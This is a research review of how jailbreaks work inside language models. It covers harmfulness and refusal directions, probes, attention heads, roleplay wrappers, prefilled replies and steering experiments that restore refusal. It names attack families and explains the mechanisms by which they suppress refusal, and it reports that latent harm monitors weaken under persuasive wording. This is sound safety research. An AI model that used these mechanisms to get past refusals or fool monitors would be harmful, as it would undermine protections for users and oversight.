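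Wu and colleagues describe recognition in the deep layers as effectively independent of the decision to refuse. This claim needs caution because Wollschläger and colleagues showed that perpendicular directions can still affect each other in later layers. One of Wu and colleagues' own steering tests also suggests that recognition still affects refusal. They wrote 100 prompts that each had an innocent and a harmful reading, and pushed the models along the harmfulness direction. Qwen then took the harmful reading in 96 cases and refused about 90 of the prompts. Mistral took it in 74 and refused about 69. Only Llama behaved as if recognition and refusal were separate, taking the harmful reading in 42 cases but refusing about 4 and otherwise mostly answering with a warning.

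Other ways of extracting the directions do not reproduce this profile. The cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2, from activations at two different tokens, is weakly positive, not strongly negative. *HARC* also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable, but tracks them in the response as well as the prompt. Even the refusal direction alone depends on how it is extracted. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) contrasts refused prompts with answered ones, whereas Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful prompts with harmless ones. It takes the direction at the last token in Qwen3-8B but at the fifth from the end in Llama-3.1-8B. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, choose the layer and direction from similarities between activations, without using the model's output. Joad and colleagues found that in Llama-3-8B, layer 16 was best for adding a refusal direction and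 layer 12 was best for removing one. The layer at which harm and refusal are said to separate therefore depends partly on how researchers define the two directions.

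## Do jailbreaks hide the harm from the model or stop it from refusing?

Jailbreaks do both, and the balance varies with the attack and the model. A successful attack usually leaves the refusal signal weak by the time the model starts its reply. The harm signal sometimes falls too and sometimes stays high. Researchers disagree about which is typical, partly because attacks differ and partly because teams use the word "harmfulness" for different measurements.

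On the hidden-harm account, a jailbreak makes the model represent a harmful request as harmless, so nothing triggers a refusal. On the intact-recognition account, the model still represents the request as harmful, but the harm signal no longer leads to a refusal. A weak refusal signal fits both accounts, because refusal depends partly on recognising harm. To tell the accounts apart, researchers have to measure the model's representation of harm separately from its refusal signal.

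### What different jailbreaks change in common

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) makes the fullest case that jailbreaks hide the harm from the model. It uses 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. The types include personas, strict formatting rules, forced opening sentences, distracting extra tasks and optimised suffixes, but not multi-turn attacks or ciphers such as base64. The main experiments use four chat models that are easy to jailbreak: Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5-14B and MPT-7B. A smaller set of tests covers three Llama models that are harder to jailbreak.

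For each effective type of jailbreak *j*, the researchers built a jailbreak vector:

v(*j*) = average over requests of (activation with the jailbreak − activation without it).

They used 282 requests and read the activations from a middle layer at the last token of the instruction. The same request appears on both sides of the subtraction, so its subject largely cancels out and the vector mainly represents what the jailbreak changed.

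In each of the four main models, the jailbreak vectors had a mean cosine similarity to one another of 0.49 to 0.66. Activations in language models tend to cluster in a narrow cone, which could make unrelated vectors look alike, so the researchers added two vectors for comparison. One was for translating requests into Italian, which rarely worked as a jailbreak, and the other was for happy as opposed to sad statements. Both were less similar to the jailbreak vectors than the jailbreak vectors were to one another, although the gap was smaller in MPT.

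Ball and colleagues then tested whether the vector from one type of jailbreak could stop another. They took about 20 successful attacks of each type that they had not used to build that type's vector, and subtracted a jailbreak vector at every token. They repeated the test with random vectors of the same length, and with jailbreak vectors with the harmfulness component removed. The table gives the share of attacks that still worked, averaged over vectors and attack types.

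| Model | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Same vector without its harmfulness component | Random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT-7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |

Random vectors stopped between 20% and 43% of the attacks, so part of any success in such a test comes from disrupting the model. The jailbreak vectors stopped nearly all of the attacks and mostly produced direct refusals, whereas random vectors sometimes produced answers that went off topic. Even a vector built from gibberish suffixes stopped attacks written in ordinary language. However, the intervention lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 16 percentage points in Qwen1.5 and by 5 points or less in the other models.

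The transfer between jailbreak types is strong evidence that very different jailbreaks move activations along a shared direction that affects refusal, but it doesn't show that this direction represents harm. Each vector compares prompts the model often answers with prompts it usually refuses, so subtracting any of these vectors pushes the model towards the state it is in when it refuses. Two jailbreaks could produce similar vectors even if they prevent refusal in different ways.

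### How much of the shared change is hidden harm?

Ball and colleagues built a harmfulness vector by having ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with most of the same words, and averaging the difference in activations between the two versions at the last token of the instruction. The matched wording makes this a better contrast than most. In every main model except MPT, the jailbreak vectors pointed away from the harmfulness vector. Successful jailbreaks also had a lower harmfulness reading at the end of the instruction than the same requests asked plainly. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT.

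Removing the harmfulness component from the jailbreak vectors barely reduced their similarity, which suggests that hidden harm is not all the jailbreaks have in common. But the third column of the table shows that the vectors became much less effective at stopping attacks. In Vicuna 13B, for example, the share of attacks that still worked rose from 2.3% to 48.0%. Harmfulness is therefore a small part of what the vectors share, but it accounts for much of their effect in most of the models. In MPT, removing it made almost no difference. The reduced vectors still stopped more attacks than random ones in all five models in the table, so something else contributes too.

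Ball and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting a single direction may not remove everything related to harm, since models represent harm along several directions. Whatever remained could explain why the vectors stayed similar and kept some of their effect.

In a second result, jailbreaks that caused larger drops did not consistently succeed more often, which is harder to explain if they work mainly by hiding harm. The two largest drops came from attacks that mix the harmful request with unrelated tasks. In Vicuna 13B, one of these succeeded 79% of the time and the other 33%. In Qwen1.5, an attack using an evil persona produced a fairly small drop but succeeded 96% of the time.

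These success rates are rough because the researchers took the more severe of two automated ratings for each reply. They also read the activations at the last token of the instruction, which is a problem for the two attacks with the largest drops. In their examples of these attacks, the harmful request sits in the middle and the prompt ends with an innocent task, such as writing a cookie recipe, so the last token belongs to that task. A low harmfulness reading there could mean that the model never represented the harm, or only that it was representing the innocent task by that point.

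The comparison also lacks two controls: failed attacks and harmless requests in the same wrappers. Either might show the same drop in the harmfulness reading.

### Probes that read jailbreaks as safe

In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with different tools. They tested seven attacks on five models: Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B, and Vicuna 7B and 13B. They trained three kinds of probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt to separate plain harmful prompts from safe ones. In Llama 2 7B, all three approached 99% accuracy from about the tenth layer onwards. They then ran the probes on jailbreak prompts and recorded the probability each probe assigned to the prompt being safe.

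In the first ten or so layers, the probes classified most jailbreaks as safe. In later layers, the results differed by attack. In Llama 2 7B, the probes classified three attacks that nest the request in fiction, a writing task or code as safe in every layer. By the final layers, they classified two others as harmful: AutoDAN and PAIR, which use automated search to find a persuasive or deceptive wording. The early results deserve less weight than the late ones because the probes were less accurate on plain prompts in the early layers.

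The main difficulty is establishing what the probes measure. He and colleagues interpreted each probe by converting its direction into the words it makes more likely. For two of the three probes, the safe end gave words such as "Sure" and "certain", while the harmful end gave "cannot" and "Sorry". The third gave mostly uninterpretable fragments. He and colleagues take these results as confirmation that the directions represent safety. But these are the opening words of agreement and refusal, and the probes are applied at the token just before the model's first word. A probe that classifies a jailbreak as "safe" there may only be detecting that the model is about to answer.

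The paper's second analysis measures agreement and refusal openly. For every attention head and MLP, the researchers calculated

refusal score = contribution to a refusal word − contribution to an agreement word.

In Llama 2 7B, one attention head in layer 21 contributed most to refusing harmful prompts, and one in layer 26 contributed most to agreeing to safe ones. The researchers scaled each head's output so that 1 is its average on the prompts where it is normally active, which are harmful prompts for the refusal head and safe prompts for the agreement head.

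| Prompt | Llama 2 7B: agreement head | Llama 2 7B: refusal head | Vicuna 7B: agreement head | Vicuna 7B: refusal head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain safe | 1.00 | −0.08 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Plain harmful | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| GCG (optimised suffix) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| PAIR (reworded by another model) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
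| ReNeLLM (reworded and nested in a task) | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| CodeChameleon (code) | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| GPTFuzz (evolved template) | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| AutoDAN (evolved template) | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The attacks tested by He et al. affected the refusal and agreement components differently, although the paper says that all of them suppress refusal and strengthen agreement. In Llama 2 7B, the optimised suffix and PAIR left the refusal head fully active and raised the agreement head almost to its normal level for safe prompts. GPTFuzz did nearly the reverse, lowering the refusal head's activity and barely affecting the agreement head. The same attack also had different effects in Llama and Vicuna, even though Vicuna derives from Llama and the important heads are in the same places. The rise in agreement matters for the dispute because neither account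 mentions it. Some attacks may leave harm recognition and part of the refusal machinery in place but outweigh them by strengthening agreement.

The researchers also report that the two analyses agree. Across prompts, the probe's probability of "safe" correlated with the shift in the heads at between 0.64 and 0.79, depending on the model. This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because they chose the agreement and refusal words that best matched the probe's direction, then used those words to select the heads. The probe and the heads therefore measure movement along closely related lines, and some correlation between them follows from the method. The head scores also measure only what a component adds directly to two words, not the effect of ablating it.

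The token-by-token analysis distinguishes jailbroken replies that begin with the answer from those that begin with a refusal and then answer anyway. At the same shift in the heads, the probe scored prompts that led to an initial refusal as less safe. In one DeepInception example from Llama 2 7B, the refusal head showed little activity throughout, and the activations resembled those for a safe prompt. In an AutoDAN example, the refusal head was strongly active during the opening apology, then subsided as the model started to help. The activations at the last token of the AutoDAN prompt alone would have predicted a refusal, which was correct only for the first sentence of the reply.

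### Evidence that recognition survives

The intact-recognition account, in which a jailbroken model still recognizes harm, was the first of the two to get experimental support. *Representation Engineering* (2023) tested whether Vicuna-13B complied with jailbreaks because it failed to recognize the harm. A harmfulness direction extracted from 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions classified held-out instructions with more than 90% accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 90% under both a simple manual jailbreak, which got past the model's refusals about half the time, and an adversarial suffix, which did so in the vast majority of cases.

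That accuracy covers all the prompts, not only those on which the attack worked, but it can be used to estimate a minimum for the successful attacks. In a related test in the same paper, the model refused only 16% of harmful instructions with the suffix, so about 84% got through. If half the prompts in the accuracy test were harmful, an overall error rate of 10% would mean that at most 20% of the harmful ones were misclassified. Even if every misclassified prompt were a successful jailbreak, at least 64 of every 84 successes, or 76%, would still have been classified as harmful. The same calculation gives a minimum of only 43% for the manual jailbreak, which the model refused 65% of the time.

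Part of this accuracy may come from wording, because the harmful instructions were blunt commands, the harmless ones came from real conversations with chatbots, and a suffix leaves the words of the request unchanged. However, *Representation Engineering* also reports an intervention that is harder to dismiss. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations raised refusals of harmful instructions with the suffix from 16% to 81%, while the model still followed 92% of harmless ones. The researchers added the same vector for every prompt, so it could not have supplied the distinction between harmful and harmless. The model must still have represented some difference between the two kinds of instruction, and strengthening the harm signal was enough to make that difference affect its behaviour.

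*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) measured harm and refusal on the same jailbreak prompts, which the 2023 work had not done. It measured whether each prompt fell closer to the cluster of refused harmful requests or the cluster of answered harmless ones, both at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the template. The paper calls the instruction result the model's belief about harmfulness and the template result its belief about refusal.

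Jailbreak prompts had negative refusal scores overall, which puts them on the side of answered requests. Their harmfulness scores varied, and for some prompts they remained high. These results support the claim in the paper's abstract that "certain jailbreak methods" lower refusal without suppressing the belief that a request is harmful. The conference slides say, without that qualification, that models identify the jailbroken prompts as harmful, which is a broader claim than the measurements support.

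Latent Guard, a classifier that the researchers built on the harmfulness clusters, gives a rough measure of how often harm can still be detected inside the model. In Qwen2, it recognised 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken the model, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content, recognised 17.8%. So most of these successful attacks still looked harmful at the end of the instruction, but a quarter did not. Persuasion is a useful test because it changes the apparent purpose of a request without hiding its subject.

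### What an adversarial suffix interrupts

Arditi and colleagues examined a single attack more closely. They found one adversarial suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B and added it to 128 harmful instructions that the model normally refused. They also ran each instruction unchanged and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token of the prompt, similarity to the refusal direction was high both for the unchanged instructions and for those with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless instructions. The results with random suffixes show that adding just any text doesn't cause this drop.

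The researchers then looked at the eight attention heads that wrote most strongly to the refusal direction. These heads attended mostly to the request when it appeared alone, but adding the adversarial suffix shifted their attention to the suffix, and they wrote much less to the refusal direction. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) likewise found that similarity to the refusal direction at the last token declined on adversarial prompts. Its conclusion that jailbreaks "directly alter" a model's safety-related activations is sound, but lower similarity to the refusal direction doesn't show what happened to the representation of harm.

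Adding a suffix doesn't change the activations at the request's own tokens, because activations don't reflect later tokens. If the model represented harm there before the attack, it still does. A suffix can only change what information later tokens receive from the request, and the shift in attention shows this directly. The same reasoning applies to prefilled replies, and *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* found that harm remains readable under them. This reasoning doesn't apply to a persona or a fictional scene placed before the request, which can change how the model represents every word that follows.

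Arditi and colleagues note that their result contrasts with a 2023 finding that a suffix leaves the harmfulness direction largely unaffected. The two results are compatible if theirs concerns refusal and the earlier one concerns harm. But they add that the direction they call refusal could instead represent harm or danger, in which case the results would conflict. Later evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately makes it more likely that the results are compatible. This is still an inference, because the two experiments used different suffixes and different models, with the 2023 experiment using a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna.

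### Why the studies disagree

Much of the evidence for hidden harm comes from the last token before the reply, where a harm reading is least trustworthy. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this directly in 15 models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. They took prompts on which two models disagreed, so that one refused and the other answered. If both models' readings reflect only the request, they should rank these prompts in the same order. A reading that predicts model A's refusals with an AUROC of 0.7 must then predict model B's with an AUROC of 0.3, because B refused exactly the prompts that A answered. The two values add up to 1, and any excess shows that each reading follows its own model's decision:

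excess = AUROC for A + AUROC for B − 1.

The median excess was only 0.04 at the last token of the instruction and 0.23 at the last token of the template. For comparison, the model's own probability of starting with a refusal word scored 0.45. The link to the model's decision at the template token also grew with depth, from almost absent in the first third of the layers to strongest in the last third.

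This undermines the probe results in *JailbreakScope* as evidence about harm. Those probes were trained on activations at the end of the prompt, using harmful prompts that models usually refuse, so in the later layers they probably measured the decision to answer. This objection applies less to the early layers, but the probes were less accurate there.

Ball and colleagues and *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* both read harmfulness at the last token of the instruction, so token position doesn't explain why their results differ. Ball and colleagues' harmfulness vector may partly measure refusal. They checked it by showing that adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, but adding a refusal direction would do the same. If the vector does include refusal, the drop in harmfulness they found under attack could be a drop in refusal. That could also explain why removing the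 "harmfulness" component weakened their jailbreak vectors.

The results from Mishra and colleagues make this suspicion less likely to be the full explanation. At the last instruction token, even readings built to capture refusal tracked the model's own decision only weakly, with an excess between 0.05 and 0.15. A harmfulness vector taken from that token should therefore contain little that is specific to the model's decision. However, their test would miss any part of a plan to refuse that all the models share.

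The same paper complicates the case for intact recognition. It rebuilt Latent Guard and tested it on harmful and harmless requests in the same jailbreak-style wrappers, then added the share of harmful requests it passed to the share of harmless ones it flagged. Guessing would give a total of 1, and the totals ranged from 0.78 to 0.96 across the 15 models. Persuasive wording also reduced Latent Guard's AUROC in every model, by between 0.10 and 0.37. A direction learned from plain requests was therefore little better than guessing on wrapped ones, even when read at the token where harm is supposed to be most visible.

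At least for persuasive prompts, the information about harm was still in the model. A probe trained on 2,000 examples per class, at the same token, no longer lost accuracy on these prompts. The wording had moved the representation of harm away from the original direction without erasing it. The recovery was less complete for jailbreak wrappers. When Mishra and colleagues set the alarm threshold using harmless wrapped requests, the probe caught fewer harmful requests than the model refused. A trained probe can also read information that the model doesn't use, so even a full recovery wouldn't show that information about harm was still reaching the refusal mechanism in a form it could respond to.

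The original evidence for a separate harm signal has another weakness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* removed the template tokens after the request to obtain enough harmful requests that a model answers. Mishra and colleagues reproduced this in 18 models and found that the models mostly became incoherent instead of complying. In Llama 3 8B, the number of harmful requests counted as answered rose from 39 to 226, largely because of replies that did not comply. The comparison between disagreeing models doesn't rely on this procedure and still supports a separate harm signal.

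Studies may also disagree because a jailbreak can lower a request's harm score a long way and still leave it closer to the harmful average than to the harmless one. Suppose harmless requests score 0 on average, plain harmful requests score 10, and jailbroken requests score 6. A researcher who measures the change could correctly report that the jailbreak removed 40% of the harm signal, while one who classifies each prompt by the nearer average could correctly report that the model still represents the typical jailbroken request as harmful. A difference like this may explain why the 2023 work found harm readable in a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, while Ball and colleagues found their largest drop in a Vicuna of the same size.

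For the same reason, the age of the models can't be the main explanation, although it limits how well the older results generalize. Nearly all the experiments on hidden harm used models released in 2023 and 2024. Recognition of harm has not simply become more robust since then. Among the models Mishra and colleagues tested, persuasive wording weakened recognition most in Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3-8B.

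An average can hide differences between prompts. A mean score of 6 could come from 100 prompts that all score 6, or from 60 prompts at 10 and 40 at 0. In the second case, each account is correct for some of the prompts, and neither describes the average. The wide spread of harmfulness scores in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* suggests that such mixtures occur, and the attack family is one likely cause. *HARC* measured harm and refusal in prompts from three attacks and found that one lowered only refusal, another lowered only harmfulness, and the third lowered both.

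## At what point does a jailbroken run part from a refusing one?

Where a jailbroken run diverges from a refusing one depends on the attack. In the roleplay jailbreaks that researchers have examined most closely, the two runs already differ at the assistant-start tokens, before the model has written a word. When an attacker supplies the opening words of the reply, the runs are identical through the assistant-start tokens and diverge only afterwards.

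Researchers have searched across both tokens and layers for the point where a jailbroken run diverges from a refusing one. They change activations at a chosen token and layer and check whether refusal returns. If it does, the outcome could still be changed at that point, but the model may have determined it elsewhere.

### Roleplay weakens the contrast before the reply begins

Chowdhury and colleagues took harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and hand-wrote a harmless counterpart for each, with the same topic, grammatical form and kind of output requested. They put both versions into four roleplay wrappers and ran them on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain harmful requests, depending on the model and collection, but on average at most 10.4% of the wrapped harmful requests.

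To see what the wrappers did inside the models, the researchers compared two arrows. The arrow p runs from the mean activation for plain harmless requests to the mean for plain harmful ones. The arrow w is the same difference for wrapped requests. Their score is

score = (w · p) / (p · p).

A score of 1 means that harmful and harmless requests are as far apart along the original arrow as they were without the wrapper, and 0 means that they no longer differ along it. For example, if p = (10, 0) and w = (3, 4), the score is 30/100 = 0.3. The score is this low because w is half as long as p and also points in a different direction.

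The researchers call the score "harmfulness retention" when they compute it over the tokens of the request, and "refusal transfer" when they compute it over the assistant-start tokens. These names overstate what the formula measures. Both scores measure how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie, and neither measures refusal.

The researchers used refusal only to group the requests, computing the scores separately for those a model answered inside the wrapper and those it still refused. The table gives the results on AdvBench, averaged over the wrappers and the last quarter of the layers.

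| Model | Request tokens, refusal lost | Request tokens, refusal kept | Assistant start, refusal lost | Assistant start, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.76 | no cases | 0.07 | no cases |

At the request tokens, the contrast kept about three quarters or more of its strength, and whether the model went on to refuse made little difference. At the assistant-start tokens, the contrast was much weaker, and it was weakest when the model answered. The pattern was the same on HarmBench, with somewhat higher scores. In the three models that still refused some wrapped requests, the assistant-start score was 0.17 to 0.25 when the model did not refuse and 0.35 to 0.40 when it did.

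The wrapper causes most of the loss at the assistant-start tokens even when the attack fails. In Llama, it lowers the score from 1 to 0.30 on requests that the model still refuses, and to 0.14 on those it answers. The difference between successful and failed attacks is only 0.15 to 0.21, but successful attacks had the lower score in all 20 combinations of model, collection and wrapper that had both outcomes. Scores vary so much between wrappers, however, that no single threshold would separate successful attacks from failed ones. In Llama on AdvBench, successful attacks with one wrapper averaged 0.26, while failed attacks with two others averaged 0.15 and 0.20.

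Some of these averages come from very small groups. Llama refused only four AdvBench requests in one wrapper and five in another. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without the small groups and with one shared reference arrow for both outcomes, and the gap remained in all three models.

A low score can mean that the wrapped arrow is short or that it points in a different direction. In Llama, the arrow had 99% of its original length at the request but 29% at the assistant-start tokens, and its cosine similarity with the original fell from 0.81 to 0.47. Shortening was a more reliable sign of a successful attack than the change in direction. A short arrow between two averages doesn't mean that the information is gone, because individual harmful requests could still differ from their harmless counterparts in directions that cancel out in the mean.

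The strong contrast at the request is evidence only about the persona and the scenario, which come before it. The instructions at the end of each wrapper come after the request, like an adversarial suffix, so they can't affect the request's own tokens. The contrast is also confounded in Llama and the Qwen models, where the plain requests came with a short system message that the wrapped ones lacked. Gemma had no system message in either condition and shows the same pattern, so the system message is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

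In the dispute over hidden harm, these results favour the view that a roleplay jailbreak leaves the harm readable but weakens its effect on refusal. They don't settle the dispute, even for roleplay, because the score measures a difference between averages, not what the model detects in each request.

### Bringing refusal back

If the weakened contrast affects the outcome, strengthening it should restore refusal. Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing part, p − w, to the activations of wrapped harmful requests at the assistant-start tokens. With the best choice of layer and strength, Llama refused every request it had previously answered, in all four wrappers and both collections. They also did the opposite, removing or reversing the part of plain requests' activations that lay along p, and models stopped refusing up to 96.8% of those requests.

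These are the best results of a wide search, measured on the same requests used to derive the vectors, and the researchers treat them as exploratory. The repair also failed in some cases. In Qwen3, it raised refusal by 99.2 percentage points in one wrapper but only 0.2 in another.

A stricter test separated the jailbreak wrapper into three parts: the persona, the scenario around the request, and the closing instructions. Across Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, the rate of harmful answers rose from 13.9% for plain requests to 80.2% with all three parts. Added one at a time, the parts raised the rate by 3.7, 5.4 and 12.5 points. Together those increases total 21.6 points, about a third of the 66.3 points added by the complete wrapper. Testing one part alone can therefore badly underestimate its effect when combined with the others. The exact size of the interaction is less certain than the large combined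 effect, because the automated judge marked about 16% of its labels as uncertain in the four-model version of this experiment.

The researchers then computed the average change that each part made to the activations at the assistant-start tokens, and steered the activations back by a multiple of that change. This time they tested on requests they had not used to compute the average. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, when they reversed the scenario's effect in prompts that also contained the closing instructions but no persona.

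| Model | Harmful answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 | +59.2 | +33.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −71.7 | +74.6 | +87.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 | +36.1 | +13.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 | +13.9 | +0.3 |

So the activations at these tokens influence the outcome, but steering with the vector mostly increases refusal in general. In Gemma, refusals of harmless requests rose even more than refusals of harmful ones. The figures for Llama average two layers that behaved very differently. At layer 12, steering cut harmful answers by 25 to 31 points and raised refusals of harmless requests by about one point. At layer 13, it cut harmful answers by 71 to 91 points but raised refusals of harmless requests by about 66.

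Steering was also less reliable when the persona was present. The same reversal worked well in Gemma, reduced harmful answers by only 14.1 points in Llama, and had no effect in Qwen3. Undoing one part of the wrapper may leave the other parts strong enough to keep the model answering.

### Three attention heads in Llama

Steering shifts a whole activation, so it can't show which components produced the change. To find those components, the researchers used activation patching in Llama-3.1-8B, with one wrapper and AdvBench requests. They ran the same request with and without the wrapper, then copied the outputs of selected attention heads at the assistant-start tokens from the unwrapped run into the wrapped run.

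Copying three heads in layer 15 cut harmful answers by 56.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 49.6 to 62.6, and raised refusals by 62.8 points. Two random groups of three heads from the same layer didn't reduce harmful answers. A third random group cut them by 37.2 points, but it included one of the original three heads. Copying all of the layer's heads at once also cut harmful answers by only 37.2 points, so some of the remaining heads probably counteract the original three.

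In the reverse experiment, copying the three heads' outputs from the run with the scenario into the run without it raised harmful answers by only 20.5 points. The heads were more effective at restoring refusals than at breaking them, which suggests that the scenario also acts through other components.

Unlike steering, the head replacement hardly changed refusals of harmless requests, which rose by 0.4 points. This is weak evidence that the edit was selective, because only 14.3% of replies to harmless requests inside this wrapper gave useful help even before the edit, and 57.4% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant.

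The researchers suspected that the three heads distinguish an instruction to carry out an activity from an instruction to analyse it. When they tested this by copying the heads' outputs between prompts that differed only in that instruction, the rate of harmful answers fell by 43.8 to 59.4 points. But copying between two wordings of the same instruction to analyse also changed the rate, by −12.5 points in one case and +25.0 in another. The heads are sensitive to phrasing, and their function remains unknown.

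The closing instructions act through different components. The MLP in layer 10 had the largest effect, and the same kind of replacement there cut harmful answers by 33.3 points. Replacing three heads in layer 12 cut them by 29.5 points. On a smaller set of 32 requests, replacing the MLP and the heads together had a larger effect than replacing either alone. Holding the heads at their original values left the MLP's effect unchanged, which suggests that the MLP does not act through them.

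Chowdhury and colleagues call the weakening "safety-relay attenuation", but they describe it as a pattern and don't claim to have identified a mechanism that carries harm information from the request to the reply. They leave open whether the heads affect refusal through the contrast that the head scores measure. They don't claim to have found a complete or unique circuit for roleplay jailbreaks, and they don't propose the edits as defences. They disclose that 230 of the 258 requests in the final test had appeared in their earlier analyses, so the result shows a stable effect on a different set of requests but is not a fully independent confirmation.

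### Prefilled replies part later

An attack that supplies the start of the reply can't work by weakening the contrast at the assistant-start tokens, because those tokens come before the supplied words, and everything the model computes up to that point is the same as in a run that ends in refusal. Both of the roleplay study's scores would therefore equal 1.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, by the independent researcher Alex Kwon, examines where refusal fails in that case. Its four main models are small (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters) and come from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Phi-3 families. They refused 63% to 100% of plain harmful requests, but at most 5% when the reply began with a short agreeable phrase. The requests they answered under attack had average harm-probe scores of 0.91 to 0.98, far above those of harmless requests. The attack can't change these scores, so they show only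 that the models had strongly registered the harm to begin with.

The harm signal still had some influence on the outcome. When Kwon tried a less committal opening on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests. The harm score predicted which requests it refused with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer. With only 70 requests, this is modest evidence, but it fits the idea that the stronger opening outweighs the harm signal rather than erasing it.

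Kwon added the harm direction at different positions in the attacked reply to find where the outcome could still change. The steering window covered the supplied words and the next 18 tokens, and its first half ended about seven tokens into the model's own text. Without steering, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused at most 7% of the harmful requests.

| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Harmful requests refused |
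|---|---|
| The onset of the reply only | 9% |
| First half of the window | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Whole window | 41% |

The first half accounts for the entire effect, but a further test showed that the change has to begin in the text that the attacker wrote. Adding the direction only to tokens that the model had generated restored refusal in at most 3% of cases. Continuing the change over the next few tokens makes the effect much stronger.

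The effect is also not very specific to the harm direction. In a related test at the same layer, the harm direction restored 48% of refusals, while 24 random directions of equal strength restored 14% on average, and one of them restored 60%. Replacing the whole activation at the start of the reply was even less informative, because refusal reached 100% whether the replacement was an average from harmful requests or from harmless ones. Any large disruption at that position seems to make the model depart from the supplied text and then refuse.

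A vector derived from the model's own refusals worked better. Kwon took the mean difference between refused and attacked runs in the early part of the reply, and added it to attacked runs on 100 new requests. Adding it over the first half of the window restored refusal in 74% of them, while random vectors of the same size restored none. In Phi-3-mini, the figure was 69%. On harmless requests with the same opening, the vector raised refusals in Qwen2.5-1.5B only from 12% to 18%, so it doesn't force a refusal by itself. The most likely reason is that later computation still draws on the request, where the harm remains detectable.

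### Continuation or suppression

A few supplied words might have such a strong effect because they suppress a safety mechanism, or because the model simply continues the text it is given, as language models do with any text. Under either explanation, an early change to the reply could restore refusal.

Kwon tried to separate them by cutting attention from the first few generated tokens back to the supplied words. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of replies with harmful procedural content fell from 51% to 18%. Cutting an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt had no such effect, and neither did cutting attention from later tokens in the reply to the supplied words.

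The same cut reduced harmful content from 64% to 25% in the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has had no chat or safety training and so has no trained refusal to suppress. The control cut left it at 64%. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, the same cut reduced harmful content from 68% to 30%. Harmful continuations therefore depend on the supplied words even in models without safety training.

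When the cut lowered the probability of the harmful continuation, the chat model shifted a larger share of the lost probability to refusal words than the base model did (0.24 against 0.03 on a concentration measure). Kwon concludes that ordinary continuation is the main mechanism, and that safety training makes the model slightly more likely to refuse once the continuation breaks.

The base-model comparison supports the first half of that conclusion well. It is weaker evidence of how small the safety-specific part is, because a base model can't be used to measure how strongly a chat model's refusal would have competed with the supplied words. The evidence is also narrow. It comes from one author, the main causal experiments used models of 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, and responses were classed as refusals using a list of stock phrases. In the 7-billion-parameter chat model, the attack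 was weaker, and cutting attention did not clearly bring refusals back, although it still reduced harmful content.

### A separate explanation for each jailbreak

Roleplay and prefilled replies diverge from refusal at different tokens, and the parts of a roleplay wrapper act through different components. Because jailbreaks vary in these ways, Kumar and Ahuja, who doubt that any single account covers them all, explain each successful attack separately.

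Their method, LOCA, starts with a plain request that the model refused and a jailbreak of that request that succeeded. It looks for the fewest changes that turn the jailbroken run back into a refusal. Each change copies the strength of one SAE feature at one token from the refused run. To choose among the many possible changes, LOCA estimates

effect = (slope of the gap along the feature) × (difference in the feature between the runs).

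The gap is how much the two runs' probabilities for the first token of the reply differ, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. LOCA makes the change estimated to shrink the gap most, then recalculates every estimate, because one change can alter the effect of the next. It repeats this up to 20 times.

In Llama-3.1-8B, about six changes were enough on average. Once the method worked reliably, Gemma-3-27B needed about nine, Qwen3-8B ten and Gemma-2-2B twelve. Two earlier methods, which rank features once and average their influence over all tokens, usually failed even after 20 changes. This suggests that a jailbreak's effect on refusal depends on particular features at particular tokens, which averaging over the prompt can hide.

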